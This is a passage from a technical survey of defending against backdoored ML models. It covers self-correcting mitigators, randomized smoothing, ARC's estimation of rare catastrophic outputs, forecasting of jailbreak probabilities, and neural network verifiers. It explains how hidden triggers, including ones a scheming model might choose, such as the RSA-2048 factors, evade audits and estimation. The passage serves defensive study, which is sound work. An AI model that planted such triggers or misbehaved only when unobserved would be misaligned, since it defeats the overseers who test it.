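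The allowed squared error must be below τ², at least for this technique. Suppose the true function has two terms with coefficient τ. A vendor could supply a model that omits either one, with a squared error of exactly τ². The mitigator would then miss the omitted term, so the vendor could influence the result.

### Discarding the tail on purpose

An auditor can't rule out a trigger by reading a suspect model's low-degree terms, even if the model is concentrated on them, because the trigger is in the spectral tail. The global method runs those terms in place of the model, which discards the tail. The user then doesn't need to rule out a trigger, provided that the correct function has almost nothing in the tail.

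Even just dropping the suspect model's Fourier terms above a certain degree can be enough to correct its answers. Suppose the correct ±1-valued function of 100 bits has exact degree 3, and the model differs from it on a fraction α of inputs. Each of the model's coefficients is then off by at most 2α. There are 166,751 coefficients up to degree 3, so the model truncated at that degree differs from the correct function by at most 333,502α at any input. If α is less than about three in a million, this difference is below 1, and rounding the truncated model's value to ±1 gives the correct answer at every input. A backdoor with the 20-bit trigger shifts that value by at most 0.32.

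The mitigator also discards correct behavior on rare inputs. In the earlier example, a chemical plant must shut down when 20 alarms sound at once. If the 20 bits are uniform, the correct rule differs from the constant rule "keep running" on fewer than one input in a million. For any τ of practical size, that constant rule is the nearby τ-heavy function. The mitigator therefore turns a correct controller into one that never shuts the plant down, while still satisfying the accuracy guarantee.

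A better algorithm could not avoid this. If the allowed error rate is above one in a million, an honest controller and a sabotaged one that never shuts down are both accurate enough, so the definition of security requires the mitigator to produce nearly the same output for both. When all 20 alarms sound, its output can depend only on the labeled examples, which will probably include no such case. The plant's owner would have to keep the shutdown rule outside the model, for instance in separate code that runs first.

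### Correcting one answer at a time

A local mitigator corrects the model's answer only at a chosen input x\*, which can take far less work than rebuilding the model. Goldwasser and colleagues give local methods for real-valued labels when inputs are drawn uniformly from a convex region inside the n-dimensional unit ball.

The method used for the parity can fail when the labels are close to a linear function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The analogous correction would add the model's answers at u and x\* − u for a random u. But x\* − u isn't uniformly distributed and can even fall outside the region, so an attacker could arrange for the model to be wrong there.

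They instead use two random points on a line through x\*. They draw x uniformly from the region, extend the line from x\* through x to the region's edge, and choose a second point x′ on it. If t is the length of this line, they choose the distance r from x\* to x′ with probability density n·r^(n−1)/t^n, which makes x′ uniform over the whole region, just as x is. Choosing x′ uniformly along the line would put it near x\* too often, because halving the radius of a ball in n dimensions leaves only 2^(−n) of its volume, so nearly all random points in the region lie far out.

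The model is therefore probably accurate at each point separately, wherever x\* is. A linear function changes at a constant rate along the segment, so the two answers determine its value at x\*. The mitigator repeats this many times, discards pairs that lie too close together, and takes the median of the remaining estimates.

This process multiplies errors by roughly n, because in high dimensions both points tend to be far from x\* and close to each other, so a small error at either one tilts the line. With n = 100, an answer correct to within 0.1 requires a model correct to within 0.00005 on 99% of inputs.

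For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator samples d + 1 points on the line and fits a degree-d curve through them. In the table, a larger security parameter s makes failure less likely and, in the second row, also makes the answer more precise. The true labels must be as close to the function in the first column as the suspect model is to the labels.

| True labels are close to | Suspect model's accuracy | Corrected answer at any input | Labeled examples | Queries |
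|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs | Within δ | None | At most 640s |
| A linear function plus symmetric noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | Within (1/n + ln(s)/s^(1/4))·δ, correct on average | s | 2s |
| A polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | Within δ | None | s(d + 1) |

The first method lets an attacker decide where in the interval of width 2δ the answer falls. The second method prevents the attacker from systematically pushing the answer up or down. It estimates the bias the attacker has introduced by comparing the model with true labels on separate examples, then subtracts it. With the constants in the proof, the bound on this method's failure probability stays above 1 until s exceeds about 10^17, so the theorem is informative only for very large s. The method may work better than the proof guarantees.

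For polynomials, the model must also be very accurate. With n = 100 and d = 3, getting an answer within 0.1 requires a model correct to within about 7 × 10^(−17), which is finer than double-precision arithmetic can represent for numbers near 1.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the answer must match the true polynomial. The zero polynomial and (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center and d is even, show why. At the center, the first equals 0 and the second equals 1, but with n = 100 and d = 4 they differ by less than 0.01 on 99.5% of the ball. If the model always answers 0, a mitigator that can only query the model cannot tell which polynomial is correct. Even when the truth is exactly a low-degree polynomial, its behavior at a rare input such as the center may barely show in its values on most of the ball.

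### Smoothing over nearby inputs

Randomized smoothing, an older defense, also queries a model at random inputs, but it chooses them close to the original input. It replaces f(x) with the average of f over noisy copies of x. If the noise flips each bit with probability η, this averaging is the noise operator T_ρ with ρ = 1 − 2η, which multiplies terms of degree k by ρ^k. With 10% flips, terms of degree 1 keep 80% of their size, terms of degree 5 keep 33% and terms of degree 20 keep about 1%.

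At the 20-bit trigger, a noisy copy still triggers the behavior only if none of the 20 bits flips. The smoothed value there is therefore

1 − 2(1 − η)^20.

At a flip rate of 10%, the average output is about +0.76, which rounds to the acceptable output, so the trigger no longer works. At 1%, the average is about −0.64, and the trigger still works. The rounded output changes at a flip rate of about 3.4%.

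Smoothing can also remove correct behavior that isn't rare. At a 10% flip rate, it erases any rule that requires seven particular bits to equal 1, even though such a rule applies to one in 128 uniformly random inputs.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, analyze smoothing that hides features at random instead of flipping them. Under this noise, a high-degree Fourier term shrinks but also contributes to lower-degree terms. If the noise keeps each feature with probability 0.9, the product of two features becomes 0.81 times itself, plus 0.09 times each single feature, plus 0.01. If a hidden feature counts as absent, an AND of k features shrinks by a factor of 0.9^k, so the 20-bit trigger again ends up at +0.76. Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy, while strong smoothing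 made it harder for the classifier to tell classes apart.

Smoothing gives the right answer at x\* only if the model is right on most inputs near x\*. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can violate this condition by corrupting the model's answers throughout that neighborhood. With 100 bits and 10% flips, 99.9% of the noisy copies of x\* differ from it in at most 20 bits. Inputs within 20 flips of x\* make up only about 5.6 × 10^(−10) of the cube. An attacker who reverses the output on all of them changes the model's average accuracy by less than one part in a billion, yet smoothing almost certainly returns the wrong answer at x\*.

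The Goldreich–Levin mitigator doesn't have this weakness. Each of its queries is uniformly random on its own, so it almost never lands in the corrupted region. The mitigator can ignore the neighborhood of x\* because it assumes that the true labels far away determine the label at x\*. Smoothing doesn't need this assumption, but it relies on the model's answers near x\*.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proposed a way to "immunize" a model each time it is used. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes that proposal as randomized smoothing of the inputs. The later paper built one of the backdoors but did not test how well smoothing would stop it.

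### When queries do not help

No mitigator can work for every distribution of inputs and use fewer resources than learning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. If the suspect model computes the true function exactly, the mitigator is a learner that can query that function. Feldman showed that a learner designed to work for all input distributions gains almost nothing from such queries. To replace them, one can draw a large enough random sample, treat it as the entire population, and run the learner on it, answering its queries from the sample. This argument fails for a learner that needs to work only for uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over the whole cube. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the mitigators above, which need to work only for uniform inputs.

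Knowing the input distribution isn't enough if the labels have no structure. If inputs are uniform but each has an independent random label, a query at one input provides no information about the label of any other. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a mitigator using k labeled examples and q queries, where k and q are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs, could be replaced by a learner that uses only about k + q examples.

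Language tasks lack the structure that self-correction requires. It needs random questions that have right answers, and a rule for combining those answers into the answer to the original question. Addition has such a rule, but nobody knows one for deciding whether a contract is enforceable. Asking a language model the same question in many different wordings and taking the majority answer is closer to smoothing, since every wording keeps the same subject and a backdoor triggered by that subject would affect them all.

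Masked prompts at least provide yes/no variables and a uniform distribution, but a prompt with half its words missing often has no correct answer, so there may be no true function to recover. The measured concentration is also too weak for the global method. If a true function had 100 coefficients of size 0.1, the method would work only with an average squared error of at most about 0.03%. The short formulas that Kang and colleagues fitted on longer prompts left far more than that unexplained, and those formulas described the models' behavior, not the correct answers.

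Finding new rules is slow. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions*, experts have had to derive self-reductions by hand for more than four decades, and existing methods use only a handful of query forms, such as x + r and x·r. The paper proposes a partly automatic search that runs a program on random values, fits possible relations by regression and then formally verifies them. More recent work on correction has also focused on algebraic problems. For example, *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) concerns linear problems such as multiplying a matrix by a vector.

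Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. They leave open whether broader families of functions with such rules are common in real data, and whether a mitigator that could read a model's weights, instead of only querying it, would need less structure in the true function.

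## Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Where no rule exists for correcting a model's answers, an auditor may still want to know how often the model fails. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, poses this problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as a doomsday device. A second program, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a proposal is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Let M be the assistant, C the detector and P a distribution over project descriptions. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating

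p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from P,

when p is smaller than one over the number of runs the auditor can afford.

These small probabilities matter because a change in the inputs can make them large. Estimating them could also help expose deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model might occasionally misjudge its situation and misbehave during a test. An honest model would almost never produce a catastrophe by accident, so ARC argues that even a rough estimate of p could distinguish the two. This requires a good enough detector, because p leaves out any catastrophe that the detector has no chance of recognizing. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it extra time to examine each proposal.

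### Why a small squared error is not enough

Suppose p is one in a million and the auditor can do 10,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that none of them is catastrophic, in which case the auditor's estimate is zero. The estimate would almost certainly also be zero if p were one in a trillion.

The average squared error of an estimate from N runs is p(1 − p)/N, which here is about 10^(−10). An auditor who runs nothing and guesses zero has a squared error of p², or 10^(−12), which is 100 times smaller. By this measure, guessing zero beats sampling whenever p is below about 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock. If exactly one combination opens the lock, zero is a very accurate estimate of the fraction that do, but one can guess zero without examining the lock.

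Squared error can be small even when the estimate of a rare event's probability is badly wrong, for the same reason that L2 error can be small when a Fourier truncation is badly wrong on rare inputs. For a rare event, the useful measure is the ratio of the estimate to the true probability.

### Two kinds of estimate, tested on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared four methods on problems small enough to check by brute force. The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, with each token chosen independently. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next.

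For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to estimate the true token frequencies. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs, and ordinary sampling would usually miss a given target in that many runs. The brute-force estimates are imprecise at the lower end of the range, since an event of probability 10^(−9) occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

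Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from another distribution Q, under which the event is more common, and correct for the change by giving each input a weight:

Pr_P[event] = E_Q[(P(x)/Q(x)) · 1_event(x)].

The 20-bit trigger has probability 2^(−20) under uniform inputs. If Q sets each of the 20 bits to 1 with probability 0.9, the trigger occurs in about 12% of samples. Each occurrence gets the weight (0.5/0.9)^20, or about 7.8 × 10^(−6), and the weighted average is again 2^(−20). A thousand samples give an estimate with a typical error of 8.5%. Ordinary sampling needs about 145 million samples for the same accuracy.

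Finding a suitable Q is difficult without knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to estimate how much each token at each position raises the target's score on average, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It still draws every token independently, so it can miss combinations. Their second method takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high. It can therefore exploit interactions between tokens, for example when the score is high only if the last two tokens match.

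The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and uses it to estimate the rare event's probability. The simpler method measures, for each input, how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It then fits a Gaussian to these gaps and calculates how often the gap would reach zero.

The more elaborate method, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

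1. Record the model's final internal activity, a list of 512 numbers, on n random inputs.
2. Split each list into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Treat the two parts as independent, so that the first part from any input can go with the second part from any other. This gives n² artificial lists.
4. Calculate the fraction of these lists for which the model would output the target.

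Using 65,536 runs gives 4.3 billion combinations, but a sorting procedure avoids the need to check each one. The method never needs an input that produces the target.

To score the estimates, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to q. An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low gives 6.7, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. To avoid infinite losses, they adjusted each method's estimates using a curve of the form a·x^c + b, with a, b and c fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. An auditor would not have those true probabilities, so the methods would probably score worse in practice.

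| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both forms of importance sampling did better on average than both forms of extrapolation, and the random walk was best on the largest model. Even so, its loss of 1.48 is equivalent to overestimating every probability 11-fold or underestimating each almost fourfold. The ranking varied with the inputs. On Spanish tokens with the four-layer model, quadratic logit decomposition (1.77) beat the random walk (2.19), but on hexadecimal characters it was hardly better than a constant guess.

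Giving quadratic logit decomposition many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its assumption of independence limits it. The gap might be even wider, since ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed the two tested.

ARC stayed interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. Extrapolation could also lead to new training methods. Developers could adjust a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which means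 searching for bad inputs and training on them. Extrapolation doesn't need bad inputs, so developers could lower its estimate even when that search fails.

### Matching sampling by reasoning from structure

According to Hilton's later account, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal after this study. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this goal with a detector that fires only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition has a probability of one in a million and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one case, but ARC calculates that estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million.

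Three million runs is a minimum, because a million runs per condition produce each condition only once on average. To estimate each condition's probability with an error of about 10%, the auditor would need around 100 million runs per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10^18.

The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Checking that each pair is independent would not be enough, because three such events can be pairwise independent and still all occur together with probability 10^(−12), a million times the estimate. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of the model's structure, not from a sample.

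ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, it posits an estimator that receives the network's weights, a tolerance ε and an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the weights themselves. The estimator must meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve.
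- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

The last requirement has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example. Suppose a network with n input bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is zero. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^n, since it has confirmed only those 100 outputs and has found no structural reason for the others to match. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation.

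The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring accurate estimates on average over random contexts. A stronger version, which would be more useful in practice, requires an algorithm to find the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes.

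Matching sampling would not by itself solve the problem of rare events. When p is below about 1/N, guessing zero has a smaller squared error than using N samples, so an estimator could meet the error requirement and still give no information about p. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

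### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. The weights are random, but the estimator receives them and must estimate that particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

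The algorithm passes a summary of the input distribution, made up of cumulants, from layer to layer instead of running inputs through the network. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a layer's activity departs from a Gaussian.

Updating the cumulants after a matrix multiplication is straightforward algebra. For the nonlinear function, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, the Gaussian counterpart of the Fourier expansion for uniform bits, and drops the high-degree terms. Dropping them is safe in a wide random network because the covariance between two different units is typically only about 1/√n, where n is the width, and higher-degree terms contain higher powers of it. A unit's covariance with itself does not shrink this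 way, so the algorithm separately handles terms that involve the same unit more than once. Without this and a related correction, the error did not fall as width increased.

For a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinearities, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², if ε is at most of order 1/n. Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is longer by a factor of n. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, their best versions did better than sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order four. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

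To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinearity with a threshold that a unit seldom crosses. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. At probabilities near 2 × 10^(−6), about 100 times too small to estimate with that many samples, its relative error was below 30%. It outperformed every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10^(−8).

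Training breaks the assumption behind this success, which is that only the first few departures from a Gaussian matter. A trained network can depend on particular high-order ones. For example, the 10-wise independent distribution from the discussion of sandwiching polynomials has the same cumulants as uniform bits up to order ten, yet an event with probability one in a million under uniform bits is certain under it. If a layer's activity followed such a distribution, an algorithm that tracked four orders could not distinguish it from uniform bits.

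Working one layer at a time can also lose information. In an example that ARC credits to Thomas Read, a network computes a complicated yes/no function h(x), computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the results agree. The output is always 1, but an estimator that cannot analyze h has to treat the two results as independent coin tosses, so it estimates the probability of a 1 as ½.

ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with each step of training as the inductive step. The idea is to update an explanation after every training step to record which high-order departures have become important. ARC expects this to be much harder than the base case. Wu and colleagues trained a small network by lowering a cumulant-based estimate of its error, which was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

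### Forecasts for language models in use

Two other methods apply to full-size language models. Both rely on these models generating text partly at random, so even a prompt they nearly always refuse has some small probability of getting a harmful answer.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred prompts and predict the highest value among many thousands. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of prompts.

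Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of e^(−20), about two in a billion, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has e^(−10), about 0.005%. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the one in 100,000 will have e^(−2.5), or 8%. A developer who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no harmful output, but could still make this forecast by measuring the probabilities.

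Jones and colleagues transformed the values so that the power law became a straight line, then fit a line to the ten highest. They tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The table gives the typical factor by which forecasts missed, both for this method and for a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the transformed values.

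| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Fraction of prompts above a chosen threshold (from 1,000 prompts) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 20 | 300 |

Of those forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, so the typical factor of 50 reflects some very large misses. The line also underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

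Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but note that real attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, because generating enough prompts to check further would cost too much. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts, but have not tested it there.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by applying importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They keep the prompt fixed and build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity. The vector is the difference between the model's average activity on unsafe and safe examples. They sample answers from the unsafe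 version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's probability. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words.

The tests covered five open models, with between one billion and about 14 billion parameters, and 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Importance sampling matched such brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities near 10^(−4) from 500 answers.

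The check does not cover probabilities much below 10^(−4), because an event with that probability occurs only about once in 10,000 answers. It also leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10^(−12) that the check could not have confirmed. Angell and colleagues also need access to the model's weights, and they rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

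Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. A language model rewrote each request in 25 ways that were not meant to make it more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be useless for a paraphrase, so an auditor would have to combine this method with one that covers a distribution of prompts, such as Jones and colleagues'.

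### Events that no sample contains

These methods would give very different results for a model that behaves normally unless 20 particular features are all present. Suppose no test input contains all 20.

The method of Angell and colleagues would correctly estimate a low probability of harm for each prompt tested, because it varies the answers and not the prompts. The forecast of Jones and colleagues can predict failures worse than any in the test, but only if they continue the trend of the ten worst prompts. A trigger that raises the probability of harm from nearly zero to nearly one would not follow that trend, and it could not be detected from the test data.

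Importance sampling over inputs must draw at least one triggering input from the altered distribution, but it doesn't need one from the original distribution. If the model adds up evidence for the trigger, each feature raises the score a little, and the search can follow the gradient. If the score stays flat until all 20 features are present, or depends on a hash, the gradient doesn't help the search and the estimate will probably be zero.

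Quadratic logit decomposition can give a positive estimate even when no sample contains the event, because it combines activity from different inputs in new ways. It works best when the event is a new combination of parts that already appear in the samples. If the trigger switches on an internal feature that stayed off in every sample, the method has almost no information about what that feature does.

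Cumulant propagation uses no samples, so in principle it can register a feature that has never been active. It is the only one of these methods designed to work in that case. But it works reliably only for wide random networks, which contain no planted triggers.

### Triggers built to be hard to find

Even a perfect estimate might not help against a trigger that someone, or the model itself, chose because it is hard to find. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory for a little over a year, argues this in the series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model could recognize the correct factors by multiplying them.

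The probability that a random number of the right length is one of the two factors is around 10^(−308). An auditor with a perfect estimator would therefore get a figure of that size, and training the model to reduce it would have no practical effect. Once someone publishes the factors, the probability could jump to nearly 1. Matolcsi says ARC accepts that it would need more sophisticated versions of the method for such cases, but that no one has proposed a solution.

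He doubts that the estimates are possible even for less contrived events. In one of his examples, ChatGPT receives ten random dictionary words, and the task is to estimate the probability that it writes a response of at least 100 words that ends in a particular threat. ChatGPT could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how to add up their probabilities.

The probability of a rare failure on real inputs also depends on how properties of those inputs are correlated. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a failure probability of 8 × 10^(−12), but if the properties tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as two in 10,000. The correlation depends on what people write, so it cannot be determined from the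 model's weights alone.

ARC replies that its estimates don't have to be accurate in an absolute sense. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P = NP. It considers a model that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with many clauses, where each clause contains three different variables and any one of them can satisfy it. A random input satisfies one clause with probability 7/8, so for a random formula with 100 clauses, a reasonable estimate is (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate would be too low if training had selected a formula that inputs often satisfy. But the training process would then have contained the information that made the formula special, and ARC hopes that a second process running alongside training could record it. Likewise,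 if the model has information that a certain input is coming, the estimate should use that information.

Matolcsi finds it unclear what it means to know as much as the model. If the standard refers to a probability that a scheming model considers while it plans, the task is to get the model to reveal what it knows. That is an older unsolved problem, and he does not see how passing distributions through a network would help. If the standard refers to what the training process "knows" about some accidental behavior, he says he still cannot explain the idea after a year at ARC. He does think a rough estimate could be a useful training signal, even if nobody can treat it as a true probability.

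His criticism predates the result on random networks, and ARC now puts more weight on watching the training process. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, gives one reason. Most cryptographers believe that the kind of program scrambling Christiano and colleagues assumed in their proof about undetectable backdoors is possible. If a model's weights could hide a trigger this way, analyzing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case, but someone who had watched the structure form might still have a record of it. According to the account, correlations in real inputs can safely be learned from samples, because nothing has optimized nature to deceive the auditor, as training might have done to the model.

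ARC remains committed to this plan. In the personal account *Returning to ARC* (2026), its new executive director calls the research an ambitious bet and makes it the main focus for the next six months. The director acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of using the structure that training creates to improve an estimate, and writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

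## Proving a property for one input or for every input

Even an accurate estimate of a failure probability doesn't show whether a particular answer is right or whether any bad input exists. A proof can sometimes settle both questions, but it requires more information than a sample of the model's outputs.

### What testing alone cannot rule out

An auditor who can only submit inputs to a model and observe the outputs must try all 2^n inputs to prove that none gives −1, even if each query can depend on earlier answers. Suppose the auditor's procedure, run on a model that always outputs 1, stops without trying some input a. The procedure would get the same answers from a second model that outputs −1 at a and 1 everywhere else. It would therefore reach the same verdict on both models and be wrong about one of them.

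Choosing queries at random does little to reduce the number needed. If the auditor makes q queries, its chances of trying each of the 2^n inputs add up to at most q, so there is at least one input that it tries with probability at most q/2^n. To have an even chance of finding a single bad input wherever it lies, the auditor needs at least 2^(n−1) queries. For 100-bit inputs, at a billion queries a second, that takes about 20 trillion years.

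The argument assumes that the auditor knows nothing else about the function. This assumption fails for self-correction, which uses a known rule relating the function's outputs at different inputs. It also fails if the auditor can read the model's weights.

### Bounding a network over a region

Neural network verifiers, like the one Hadad and colleagues used, try to prove that a condition on the output holds for every input in a region. Most verifiers handle networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an incoming sum z.

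Take two inputs between 0 and 1 and a network with two such units:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which no input can produce.

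Splitting into cases fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first unit is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the verifier proves the bound without testing any of them.

With k units that could be either on or off, there can be 2^k cases, so modern verifiers try to tighten the bounds before they split. They replace each unit with a straight line that never lies below it. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves exactly 1, so this example needs no splitting. For larger networks, the bounds are usually still somewhat loose, and the verifier then splits, recomputes the bounds in each case, and repeats, a method called branch and bound.

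The 20-bit trigger function fits in a single unit:

f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x₁ + … + x₂₀ − 19).

Interval bounds immediately show that f could fall to −1, and the signs of the weights show which input produces that value. An attacker could implement the same function in a network where the bounds are loose and there are too many cases to check, but a sound verifier would then run out of time and return "unknown" rather than wrongly report that the property holds.

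### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition compares verifiers on common hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks ranging from 275 parameters to 138 million. The task details in the table come from this report and the previous year's, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

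| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advisories obey ten fixed rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
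| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label stays the same under small changes to chosen pixels |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 tasks vary only one pixel, and one 67-million-parameter network in the competition has only two inputs. The transformers are hard to verify even though they are tiny. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and three attention heads so that verifiers might succeed, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Butler and colleagues pruned has almost 60 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

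For language models, the guarantees cover only very small changes to the input. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen (2025) proves that one form of randomized smoothing withstands every possible attack up to a size that averages about two changed tokens, or an added suffix of about six tokens.

Verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. The 2025 entrants included SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches for the worst outputs and declares a property safe if it finds no violation. Kaulen and colleagues credited it with 1,122 "safe" verdicts, more than most of the real provers, but also counted 55 incorrect or unsupported answers, while no other tool had more than five. They also found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. A proof about exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover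 the rounded arithmetic of the deployed program.

### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017 Guy Katz and co-workers proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network, and the competition includes a set of networks built on the same idea.

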